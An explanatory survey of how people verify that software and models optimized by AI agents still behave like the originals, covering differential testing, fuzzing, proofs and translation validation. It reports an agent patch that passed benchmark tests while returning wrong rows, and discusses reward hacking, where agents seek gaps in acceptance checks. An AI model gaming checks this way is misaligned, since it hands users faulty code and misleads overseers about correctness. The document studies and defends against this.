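# Checking that software and models behave the same after an AI agent optimizes them

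## What an optimizing agent changes and what "same behavior" means

Optimizing software means making it run faster or use fewer resources without changing what it does. Engineers do this by hand, compilers do some of it automatically, and AI agents (language models that read files, edit code and run commands on their own) now do it too. The reference is the version before the change, and the candidate is the optimized version proposed to replace it. A candidate preserves behavior if it matches the reference in every respect that someone has declared important. An acceptance check is any test, proof or review that decides whether the candidate may replace the reference. It can wrongly pass a candidate that changed required behavior (a false accept) or wrongly refuse one that did not (a false reject).

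Agents have become good at making code faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, pooled ten public submissions on 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that use real code repositories. On 384 of the tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the speed of the human expert's optimization. All 450 tasks had at least one submission that passed the benchmark's tests. How much a passed test reveals about the code's behavior is a separate question, and one of the GSO tasks is a good first example.

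### A check that reads three row numbers

Hugging Face Datasets is a Python library that stores machine-learning data in tables. Its `select()` function takes a list of row numbers and returns those rows. Until June 2022, the function always built an index mapping, a lookup table that links each position in the result to a row of the original. In the code change that ended this, lhoestq (2022), one of the project's developers, pointed out that the library can take a single slice of the table when the requested rows are consecutive. One user reduced the time for an export from 2 minutes 31 seconds to 1.64 seconds by slicing the table directly.

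The slice is correct only if the row numbers are consecutive, so lhoestq's code compares each entry in the list with a counter and stops at the first mismatch. A reviewer timed this check at about 0.66 seconds for a Python list of ten million entries and 2.43 seconds for a NumPy array of the same length.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned 102 expert optimizations of this kind into tasks for agents. The agent gets the unoptimized code and a performance test, and its patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. In a later post on patches that passed those checks, Shetty and Jain (2025) described a solution to the Datasets task by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The expert solution compares every entry, but the model's version reads only the first, the middle and the last. If the rows are consecutive, the last entry equals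 the first + length − 1, and the middle one equals the first + half the length (rounded down). The model's code takes the slice if both match.

| Rows requested | Last entry matches? | Middle entry matches? | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | yes | yes | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (correct) |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | no, 8 needed | not compared | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 (correct, by the slow path) |
| 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 | yes | yes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (wrong row) |
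| 0, 3, 2, 1, 4 | yes | yes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (wrong order) |

The list [0,1,2,7,4] starts at 0 and has five entries, so if it were consecutive, its middle entry would be 2 and its last would be 4. Both match, so the function slices five rows starting at row 0 and returns row 3 in place of row 7, with no error message.

The benchmark's tests used consecutive ranges, reversed ranges and random row numbers. The first two give correct results, as the table shows. Random lists almost never trigger the fault. In a list of three or more row numbers drawn independently from a table of 10,000 rows, the middle and last entries each have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the pattern, so the chance that both fit is at most 1 in 100 million. However, swapping two rows in a sorted list triggers the fault immediately.

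GSO's prompt includes instructions to keep the repository functionally equivalent to the original and not to optimize for the specific test inputs, but the tests don't fully enforce them. In a sample test published by Shetty and colleagues, NumPy performs three rounds of text replacement on a whole book plus 1,000 random strings, but the test compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries. A candidate that garbled every entry after the fifth would pass.

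### The optimization loop

An optimizing agent rarely stops at one attempt. It edits the code and submits a candidate, the acceptance check passes or rejects it, a timer scores what passed, and the agent uses the result to try again. *KernelArc* (2026) describes such a system for GPU kernels, small programs that each run one computation in parallel on a graphics processor, and states its goal as a search under a constraint:

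k\* = arg max S(k; W, H), subject to C(k, w) = 1 for every w in W

Here k is a candidate, W is a set of test workloads, H is the hardware and software environment, S is the speed score, and C equals 1 when the candidate passes on workload w. The system rejects any kernel that fails even one case, however fast it is. A correct kernel that beats the best one so far replaces it, though the system may temporarily keep a near-best variant as a starting point for further edits.

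*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes one round of a similar loop. A hardware profiler measures where the current kernel spends its time. The agent looks up notes on the chip and known pitfalls, then writes a plan that names the bottleneck, the target speedup and the risks to correctness. It makes one kind of change at a time, such as changing the memory layout. The harness checks correctness before speed, rejects a faulty kernel immediately, and times a correct one against the last accepted version.

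The constraint covers only the inputs in W, which is a finite list, so a candidate that computes wrong results on other inputs still satisfies it. If the candidate is wrong because it skips work, it is probably also faster than candidates that do all the work, and will rank above them. The more faulty candidates an agent submits, the more likely it is that at least one will pass. Suppose a check catches 99% of faulty candidates and an agent submits 100 of them, with faults that are independent of each other. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation assumes that the agent finds gaps in the check by accident, but some agents seek them out, which researchers call reward hacking.

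### What agents optimize

Much of this work concerns ordinary source code. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives agents whole codebases that are correct but deliberately slow. The fix might be a compiler setting, a better memory layout or a different algorithm. GPU kernels and other numerical routines are another large target, because a few of them account for much of the running time of scientific programs and AI models. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) collects 722 such routines, from single loops to parts of weather and molecular-dynamics codes.

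Agents also optimize models. In *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had eight hours and one GPU to fit a language model into a storage limit. Agents did this mostly by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, and they also had to write the code that runs the smaller model. Six agents attempted six of these tasks each, and 29 of the 36 resulting models passed the acceptance tests.

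Agents have more freedom with pipelines, which chain several model calls to process documents, than with any of these. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2025) built an optimizer whose agents swap in cheaper models, replace model calls with Python code, and split or merge steps. In one case, a public defender's office in California had a pipeline that used a single model call to search police reports and trial transcripts for circumstances that lengthen a sentence, such as the use of a firearm. After four rewrites (a cheaper model, documents cut into chunks, and two improved prompts), the best version found these circumstances more accurately and cost less.

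That last result is hard to describe as preserving behavior, because the user wanted different answers from the ones the reference gave. The optimizer runs each variant on sample documents and scores it with a function the user supplies, so the score serves the same purpose as the reference in the GSO tasks. If the function doesn't measure something the old pipeline did well, a variant can lose that strength without scoring lower.

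### Three relations of sameness

The strictest relation between a reference f and a candidate f′ is exact equality, meaning f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) require exact equality and ask agents to minimize running time subject to a machine-checked proof of it. The old program then serves as the complete specification, so nobody has to write another.

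Someone has to decide what counts as output before applying the formula. When lhoestq's version of `select()` takes a slice, it returns an object without an index mapping, so the stored data differ from before but every row is the same. A developer who cares only about the rows would consider the two results equal, unlike one whose code reads the mapping.

Someone also has to decide which inputs x covers. Cui and colleagues note that tailoring a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering in one setting and a benchmark shortcut in another. Ye and colleagues offer a clean way to specialize, in which the agent writes a fast function g that need only be right on inputs with some property P and proves that f(x) = g(x) whenever P(x) holds. It then deploys a combined function that uses g when P(x) holds and f otherwise, so the result equals f everywhere. The row shortcut has this form,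 with "the row numbers are consecutive" as P and the slice as g. The expert's code tests P itself, but the agent's code tests a weaker property that [0,1,2,7,4] also has, and f and g don't agree on every input with that property.

Exact equality is often stricter than necessary. Computers round decimal fractions, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A parallel kernel gets much of its speed from adding numbers in a different order, so requiring identical digits would reject nearly all such kernels. A looser requirement is that R(f(x), f′(x)) holds for every x, where R is a stated relation. Most often, R requires the two outputs to differ by no more than a set tolerance.

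Budanaz and colleagues require whole numbers and true-or-false values to match exactly. Each floating-point output y must satisfy |y − y_ref| ≤ atol + rtol·|y_ref|, where y_ref is the reference value, atol is a fixed allowance and rtol sets an allowance proportional to |y_ref|. For an output that sums ℓ terms, they raise atol to at least ε·√ℓ times the largest reference output, where ε is the rounding unit of the number format. They use √ℓ because independent rounding errors partly cancel. For a million terms in single precision, where ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, this minimum is roughly 0.012% of the largest reference output. Using ℓ instead of √ℓ would raise it to 12%, large enough to hide a real mistake. They also bound the error of the output as a whole, because many small deviations can each pass and still add up.

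Unlike equality, agreement within a tolerance also doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. If A is within tolerance of B, and B is within tolerance of C, A and C may differ by up to twice the tolerance. In a loop that accepted twenty candidates, each compared only with the one before it, the final version could differ from the original by up to twenty times the tolerance. Comparing every candidate with the original prevents this.

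Even a tolerance is the wrong test for language models, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. Its output f(x) is a probability distribution, so there is no single correct answer to match. Even with sampling switched off, a compressed model will often phrase its answers differently from the original. "Same behavior" therefore has to mean statistical agreement, in which some measured quantity, averaged over many inputs, stays within a stated margin. Zhong and colleagues set the margin for accuracy at A(f′) ≥ 0.8·A(f), where A is the mean score on three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and trivia questions. If the original scores 80%, a compressed model passes with 64%. Their search uses finer feedback, which measures how much worse the compressed model is than the original at predicting text the original wrote. On average, this equals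 the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-word distributions, which is zero only when the distributions are identical.

An average from a sample is uncertain. The accuracy test uses 150 questions, fifty per benchmark, and a score of 80% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. Statistical agreement also misses differences on rare inputs, which makes it a poor choice for a function like `select()`. For example, on random lists from a 10,000-row table, the three-entry check agrees with the reference at least 99.999999% of the time.

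### Why no procedure settles every case

No tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program p and input i, whether p ever finishes when it runs on i. Suppose program A returns 0 immediately, and program B runs p on i and then returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when p finishes on i, so a tool that could decide equivalence for every pair could also determine whether any p finishes on any i, which Turing proved impossible.

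The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual pairs have proofs that a person or an agent can find. The theorem also doesn't apply to functions that always finish and accept only finitely many inputs, since trying every input would show whether two such functions behave the same. But a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that compared a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years.

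Every practical check therefore has limits. Testing leaves most inputs untried. A search for a proof may fail. Ye and colleagues point out that a candidate can be fast and equivalent to the original, but too hard for the agent to prove equivalent within its budget, so a correct optimization goes unused. Their method also doesn't cover file reads and writes or calls into code written in other languages, because the proof language does not define what those operations do.

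People who build and study these systems disagree about which shortcomings to accept in a check. Advocates of comparative testing run the reference and the candidate on the same inputs, preferably ones the agent has never seen, and accept the candidate if they find no difference. Advocates of proof want a machine-checked argument that covers every allowed input before the candidate replaces anything. Others rely on review and staged release. They argue that some requirements appear in no test or theorem, so someone should read the change and a small share of users should receive it before the rest do. For models, whose answers vary anyway, many researchers settle for statistical agreement, with enough measurements to bound how far quality could have fallen.

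## The case for testing old and new versions side by side

A test needs an input and a correct answer to compare the result with. A computer can generate millions of inputs, but a person usually has to work out the answers. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) called judging the results the "ugliest problem in testing".

Optimization mostly removes this problem because the old program still runs, and whatever it returns for an input is the expected result for the new one. Differential testing runs both programs on the same inputs and compares what they do, so testers can get as many expected results as they need without writing a specification. It works for any language or system that a tester can run. The old program can be in C++ and the new one in Rust, and the comparison can include changes to files on disk, which the proofs that Ye and colleagues require don't cover.

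The reference also has behavior that nobody wrote down, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of rows in a result. Other programs may depend on these details, and a comparison that includes them will show when they change. However, the comparison also treats the reference's bugs as correct. McKeeman noted that comparing an old compiler with its replacement flags every new result that disagrees with the old one, whether or not the new one is right. People usually want these differences flagged when they check an optimization, because a candidate that fixes a bug has still changed what its users receive, and someone should decide separately whether to accept that change.

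### How the method grew out of compiler testing

McKeeman worked on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. If two C compilers are given the same valid program, the executables they produce should print the same output. The DIGITAL team generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the results to find differences.

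The quality of the input mattered a great deal, because random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. The team therefore built its generator up through seven levels. These went from random characters to grammatical programs, then to programs that ran without breaking the rules of C and printed enough of their variables to reveal a difference. Even the middle levels exposed bugs, such as a compiler that rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`.

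A disagreement on a random program of 500 or 600 lines doesn't help a developer much, so the team also used a tool to shorten failed tests automatically. It removed a statement or changed a constant to 1, ran the test again, and kept the change if the test still failed. This often took 10,000 or more compilations and typically left a few lines. The same procedure would work on the faulty `select()` function from the Datasets task, which checks only the first, middle and last row numbers. A failing list of 500 row numbers could shrink to [0,5,2,3], for which the function returns row 1 instead of row 5. It could not shrink to three entries, because the function would then check every entry.

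*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) improved the method with a program generator called Csmith. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, so correct compilers can produce different results for programs that do these things. Csmith writes programs that avoid all 191 and don't depend on 52 other choices that the standard leaves to the compiler. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If the checksum from one compiler's version of the program differs from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug.

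Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Developers had already been testing these compilers for years, mostly with fixed test suites. These results are a close precedent for optimizing agents because Csmith mainly targets the part of a compiler that transforms code to make it faster.

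Testing two versions of one program is simpler than testing rival compilers because it doesn't require a vote among outputs. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe how engineers at Google run two versions on the same input because hand-written test cases can't keep up with a codebase of billions of lines.

### Choosing the inputs

Most projects start with a regression suite, a set of tests that earlier versions passed and every new version must pass. It is quick to run and usually contains a test for each past bug that caused trouble. But it covers only the inputs someone thought of. For example, the benchmark's tests for `select()` included no list like [0,1,2,7,4].

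Fuzzing automatically generates large numbers of inputs, including ones people didn't think of. It isn't guaranteed to find an input on which two programs differ, because the search has to rely on heuristics (*Towards Differential Program Analysis*, 2003).

Someone also has to specify which inputs the fuzzer should treat as legal. Suppose the reference finds a name in a list by reading every entry, and the candidate uses binary search, which is much faster but works only on sorted lists. If every caller sorts the list first, the two versions behave the same in practice, but a fuzzer that generates unsorted lists will report a difference, which is a false reject. If one caller doesn't sort and the fuzzer generates only sorted lists, the check will miss the difference, which is a false accept.

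The shape of the inputs matters as much as their number. The faulty `select()` almost never fails on random lists, but it fails much more often on a list of ten consecutive row numbers with two of them swapped. The agent's code reads the first, sixth and tenth entries, and it returns the rows in the wrong order whenever the swap avoids all three. Of the 45 possible swaps, 21 do, so one such test has a 47% chance of exposing the fault. McKeeman similarly made extra tests by adding or deleting a character or word in an existing one.

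Coverage guidance automates part of this search. A tool adds markers to the program that record which parts of the code run. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it. The fuzzer then makes small changes to the saved inputs and tries the results, again saving any that reach new code. This helps it get past early checks that would stop most random inputs.

However, tests can run a piece of code without revealing its bugs. A consecutive list and a reversed one are enough to run both the fast and the slow path of the agent's `select()`, and both lists give correct results. Yang and colleagues found that adding Csmith's programs to the existing test suites of two major compilers, GCC and LLVM, did not significantly raise coverage, yet those programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed.

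Some tests don't need the reference. In a property-based test, a developer states a rule that every result must satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For example, `select()` must return as many rows as the user asked for. The faulty version passes this test. A metamorphic test checks how the results for two related inputs relate. For example, reversing the list of row numbers should reverse the rows. The faulty version fails this test on [0,1,2,7,4]. It returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, but for the reversed list it takes the slow path and correctly returns 4, 7, 2, 1, 0. Both kinds of test are useful when the reference is too slow to run thousands of times, and they can also find bugs that both versions share.

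Mutation testing measures how well tests catch faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant is "killed". If every test passes, the mutant survives, which often means that the tests run some code without checking what it does, though some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect any output. A mutant that corrupted just the sixth entry of NumPy's result would survive the GSO test that compares only the first five, and a developer could then fix the test before giving the task to an agent.

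### How much a clean run shows

If a candidate gives a wrong result on a fraction p of inputs, a random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, this is 13.5%. With 10,000 inputs it falls to about 0.005%.

People usually have the reverse problem, where they have run n tests without a disagreement and want to know how large p could still be. The largest p that would produce a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the candidate fails on no more than about 3/n of inputs.

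After 2,000 clean tests this bound is 0.15%, so a function that runs ten million times a day could still return 15,000 wrong results in that time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests. If each version needs a millisecond per input, those tests take 50 minutes per version, which is why advocates of this method think it takes little computing time.

The most important assumption is that the test inputs resemble real use, since p is the failure rate on the inputs that the tester drew. For `select()`, a test with 2,000 random lists would miss the fault more than 99.99% of the time, while a test with ten of the swapped lists would miss it only 0.2% of the time. The clean run is accurate for random lists, but it is almost no evidence of how the function behaves for a user who rearranges sorted data. Replaying inputs recorded from real use helps, although a one-week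 recording may lack inputs that occur only at the end of the year.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. A thousand small variations of one file provide less information than a thousand unrelated files.

The agent must not have seen the test inputs, because it could then write code that handles only those cases. Repeated attempts also make a faulty candidate more likely to pass, so a tester should draw fresh inputs for the final candidate and run them only once.

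Side-by-side testing can catch a difference only if it shows up in what the tester compares. Each version also has to give the same output when run twice on the same input, so the tester must fix or ignore timestamps and random numbers. For numerical code, the comparison needs a tolerance for small rounding differences.

### How often ordinary tests miss a changed program

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, compared ordinary tests with fuzzing on the same rewritten code. They took 364 Python problems with reference solutions from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS benchmarks. Six language models rewrote each solution once to make it faster and once to simplify it. The prompts included an instruction to return the code unchanged if the model could not improve it safely.

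This produced 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 remained after the researchers removed those that timed out or failed to compile. The fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each whole program, following input constraints that GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked in earlier work. A rewrite with even one mismatch counted as not equivalent.

By this standard, 933 rewrites (26%) changed the program's behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The overall rate was nearly the same for speed requests and simplicity requests, though GPT-4o changed behavior more often on speed requests in all three benchmarks.

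The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 programs whose behavior had changed, or just under 22%. APPS and MBPP each missed about 22%, even though APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may check the same paths through the code. If all the equivalent rewrites passed, 2,807 rewrites passed in total, and about 7% of those behaved differently from the originals.

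The 19–35% range is a poor guide to current agents. It comes from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and five open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had one attempt and could not run its code or see a failed test, whereas an agent can do both and repair its mistakes. The share that the tests missed is more relevant today, because it depends largely on the tests. That share could be higher or lower for stronger models, which probably make fewer obvious mistakes. By the formula above, fuzzing with 2,000 inputs has a 13.5% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a thousand, so the real number of changed programs may be higher than 933. An input constraint that was too loose would instead make the count too high.

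### Letting agents write the tests

The tests in that study came with the benchmarks. Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a system in which agents write their own tests while porting a program to another language. The target language is Lean, in which agents can also prove their later optimizations correct. Almost no everyday software is written in Lean, so AQUEDUCT translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, using the original as the reference.

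Three agents port each program separately, using different strategies so that they make different mistakes. One ports everything at once. Another sorts the program's behavior into families, such as subcommands or output formats, and prepares test inputs for each family before writing it. The third keeps a written list of every family and its status. The system then freezes the finished ports, and three more agents design tests. They look for inputs at the edge of what the program allows, code that no test has reached, and inputs on which the ports disagree. If two ports give different answers, at least one differs from the original, so every disagreement makes a useful test.

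A program with no AI in it makes the decisions. It runs each port and the original on the same inputs and compares their exit status, their output byte by byte, their changes to files and whether they timed out. It picks the port that agrees most with the original, weighting the families so that many easy cases can't hide a missing command. Other agents then repair that port. The system keeps a repair only if it fixes a failure without breaking a test that passed before. It also withholds some of the tests from the repairing agents. Repair alternates with more test writing until the port agrees with the original on every test or the budget runs out. Finally, the system checks the port for stored answers and for hidden calls to the original program.

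Ye and colleagues tried this on 40 programs of between 258 and 1.5 million lines. They scored the ports on 18,642 tests that the originals passed and that no agent had seen. AQUEDUCT's ports passed 87.68% of them, compared with 68.17% for a single agent's ports. On nine of the programs, the single agent's port failed every test. On twelve others, it handled common uses about as well as AQUEDUCT's port but failed tests of rare combinations of options, malformed input and exact error messages.

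The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Setup | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.68% |
| One round of repair | 79.22% |
| No coverage guidance | 77.88% |
| No mutation testing | 77.63% |
| One porting strategy (the best of the three) | 72.96% |
| Single agent, no system | 68.17% |

Having competing ports made the largest difference. No single strategy was best everywhere, and repairs rarely changed a port's overall structure, so a bad start was hard to fix later. Removing either coverage guidance or mutation testing hurt results more than limiting repair to one round, because agents can repair only the faults that a test exposes. The tools alone were not enough, since a version that used them in a fixed order, with no way to return to an earlier step, did worse than the single agent.

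To evaluate the generated tests, Ye and colleagues planted faults in the original programs. The generated tests caught 28 of 36 faults, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 17. The generated tests caught 12 faults that the hidden tests missed, and missed one that the hidden tests caught. This is good evidence that agents can write better tests than those included in a benchmark. But in a larger set of 190 planted faults, the generated tests caught only 101 (53%). These tests checked only the output of whole programs, which many internal faults never affect. Some of the 89 missed faults may therefore be harmless, but real faults could still pass.

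A generated test suite can greatly overstate how closely a port matches the original. The port of 7-Zip, a file archiver with about 253,000 lines of code, passed 541 of the 579 tests that the agents had written for it (93%), but only 554 of the 883 hidden tests (63%). When the budget ran out, the system had still not established 938 of the behaviors it had listed.

### Checking every change in practice

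Some developers already run comparisons like these throughout their work with agents. Anthropic's safeguards for production code written by its model Claude include many tests, automated reviews and AI-powered fuzzers that run every day, according to a description quoted in Willison (2026).

A more detailed example comes from the web browser project Ladybird, where Kling (2026) used coding agents in early 2026 to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The goal was to change the language rather than increase speed, but the developers still had to show that the new version did the same as the old. From the start, Kling required byte-for-byte identical output for both the syntax tree that the parser builds from a script and the bytecode (compact instructions for the engine) that the compiler produces from that tree. Comparing the syntax tree as well as the bytecode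 makes it easier to tell where a difference began.

The port took about two weeks and came to roughly 25,000 lines. Both versions gave the same results on 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of the project's own. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these numbers, because people chose the tests instead of drawing them at random from real scripts. Kling therefore also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every script the pages loaded. Those scripts are much closer to what users will run than the tests are. The new version is now the default, but Ladybird (2026) kept a setting that runs both and compares them.

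Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) used a similar check for an actual optimization in *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*. Their program, VieCut, finds the minimum cut of a network, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network in two. Claude Opus 5 proposed one change at a time. Under the researchers' rules, a change was accepted only if the program finished on all 53 test networks, found the same minimum cut as the original on each, and ran faster on average. Of 44 changes, 23 met these conditions. On a single processor thread, the geometric mean running time fell from 25.0 to 7.28 seconds.

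A minimum cut suits this kind of check because its total weight has only one correct value for each network. But the agent tuned its changes on the same 53 networks used to accept or reject them. Some changes switch methods at a certain network size, such as 10,000 nodes, and the agent chose those sizes to suit the test networks. If a switch caused errors only on a kind of network missing from the set, all 53 answers would still match. Bader and colleagues describe the agreement as "validation, not proof", and a person reviewed all 23 accepted changes for correctness.

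## The case for proving the two versions equivalent

VieCut's answers matched on 53 networks, but they might not match on a 54th. An equivalence proof rules out such a mismatch because it is a machine-checked argument that the reference f and the candidate f′ agree on every allowed input.

Advocates of proof think it suits AI agents especially well. An agent that must supply a proof can see everything, including the inputs that testers would have to hide from it. Ye and colleagues point out that showing an agent sample inputs can affect which inputs its code handles quickly, but not whether the results are correct. Repeated attempts do no harm either, because a checker that accepts only valid proofs will reject every faulty candidate.

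The usual objection to formal proof is that someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. This is difficult even for experts, and an agent can drop any behavior that the specification leaves out. An optimization avoids the problem because the reference serves as the specification. The reference can also be as slow and simple as its author likes, since the candidate supplies the speed. (Whether the old behavior was worth keeping is a separate question.)

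### A solver at work on 8-bit numbers

For short pieces of code, a program called an SMT solver can often find the proof by itself. Suppose x is an unsigned 8-bit number, which runs from 0 to 255, and results wrap around at 256. A developer wants to replace x·8 with x << 3, which shifts x's bits left three places. To prove the two expressions equivalent, the solver tests the opposite claim, that they differ for some x. It treats x as eight unknown bits, turns both expressions into logic circuits, and searches for bits that make the outputs differ.

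Multiplying by 8 adds three zeros to the end of the binary number, and the wraparound drops the three highest bits. The shift does the same. For x = 100, both give 32, because 800 − 3·256 = 32. The solver rules out every x as a counterexample, which amounts to a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

Suppose the reference computes the average of two unsigned 8-bit numbers as b + (a − b)/2, where division rounds down and callers guarantee that a ≥ b. The candidate, (a + b)/2, saves an operation and is the same formula in ordinary arithmetic. The solver rejects it with a counterexample such as a = 200, b = 100. The reference returns 100 + 50 = 150, but the candidate returns 22 because its sum, 300, wraps around to 44.

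The two formulas disagree on 16,384 of the 32,896 pairs with a ≥ b, so a few random tests would also reveal the fault. With 64-bit numbers, though, the sum wraps around only when it reaches 2⁶⁴, and tests that average ordinary list positions would never produce a sum that large. The solver covers all pairs, including those that do.

The condition a ≥ b is part of what the solver checks. For a = 10 and b = 20, the reference wraps around and returns 143, so without the condition the solver would reject even a candidate that averages every pair correctly.

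### From superoptimizers to translation validation

Researchers needed equivalence checks long before language models, for superoptimizers, which search for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, for a Motorola processor. One of the functions returns the sign of a number x, which is −1, 0 or 1. The compiler's version took nine instructions, and the search found one with four:

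1. Double x. This moves its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store that the next instruction can read.
2. Set a second register to minus the carry flag, which gives −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled x and also subtract the carry flag. The flag is now 1 unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry flag.

For a negative x this gives −2 + 1 = −1, for zero it gives 0, and for a positive x it gives 0 + 1 = 1.

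Massalin first tested equivalence exactly, by writing each program's output as a logical formula of its input bits. This handled only about 40 programs per second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Running each program on a few chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 per second. For the sign function, these inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin then dropped the exact check, inspected the programs that passed by hand, and reported finding no incorrect program.

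Tests on those inputs can miss a bug, as a small change to the sign program shows. Suppose the third instruction is an ordinary negation that ignores the carry flag. The program still gives the right answer for every number from −1024 to 1024. But the lowest 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, wraps around to 0 when doubled. The negation then sets the carry flag to 0, and the program returns −2 instead of −1. Only this input fails, out of about 4.3 billion, so random tests would almost certainly miss the bug too.

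STOKE, a 2013 superoptimizer by Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, combined speed with an exact check. According to Ye and colleagues, it used tests to estimate equivalence during its search, then validated the result.

Compiler researchers came to a similar arrangement because verifying a whole optimizing compiler is an enormous job. LLVM, which many C, C++, Rust and Swift compilers rely on, had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021. Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998 and Necula applied to an optimizing compiler in 2000, instead uses a separate tool to compare the code before and after each compilation. The compiler may contain bugs, as long as the tool catches the outputs they affect. The method suits AI agents because the comparison doesn't depend on how the candidate was produced.

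### Alive2 and the rules of refinement

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built Alive2, a translation validator for LLVM. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which the compiler does most of its optimizing. Alive2 turns both versions of a function into formulas and uses a solver to look for an input on which the new version does something the original does not allow.

Those rules are not quite equality. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps explain why. A piece of code shifts the 8-bit number 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the lowest bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the lowest bit after the shift is 1 only when x = 2. The compiler can therefore replace the expression with the test x == 2. However, LLVM doesn't define the result of shifting an 8-bit number by eight or more places,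 because processors give different results. For x = 9, the old code has no fixed result, while the new code always returns false.

The two versions aren't equal, but no caller could have relied on an answer that didn't exist. Alive2 therefore checks refinement, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define case by case:

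| What the reference does on an input | What the candidate may do |
|---|---|
| Returns a definite value | Return the same value |
| Returns an undefined value, as after too large a shift | Return anything, but not perform a forbidden operation |
| Performs a forbidden operation, such as dividing by zero | Anything |

Refinement works in only one direction. Replacing x == 2 with the shift would be a bug, because the new code would have no definite result for x = 9.

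When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, they found 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication. LLVM's tests typically compare the compiler's output with the text a developer expects, so they can miss a bug when the developer's expectation is wrong. They can also reject correct output, for example when the compiler writes b + a where the test expects a + b. Xu and colleagues report that LLVM developers now rely on Alive2 to check proposed optimizations.

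### What bounded checks can and cannot settle

Alive2 is a bounded checker, so it examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. If the limit is ten, it won't find a fault that first appears on the twentieth repetition. Raising the limit makes the formulas larger, and the solver may run out of time or memory.

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, used Alive2 on code written by GPT-4. The model rewrote 149 small C programs so that their loops handled eight array entries at a time instead of one. The resulting code ran up to 9.4 times as fast as code from leading compilers. Taneja and colleagues first tested each program on random arrays and then gave Alive2 the ones that passed:

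| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found a difference | 37 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 verified it | 57 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 reached no verdict | 31 |

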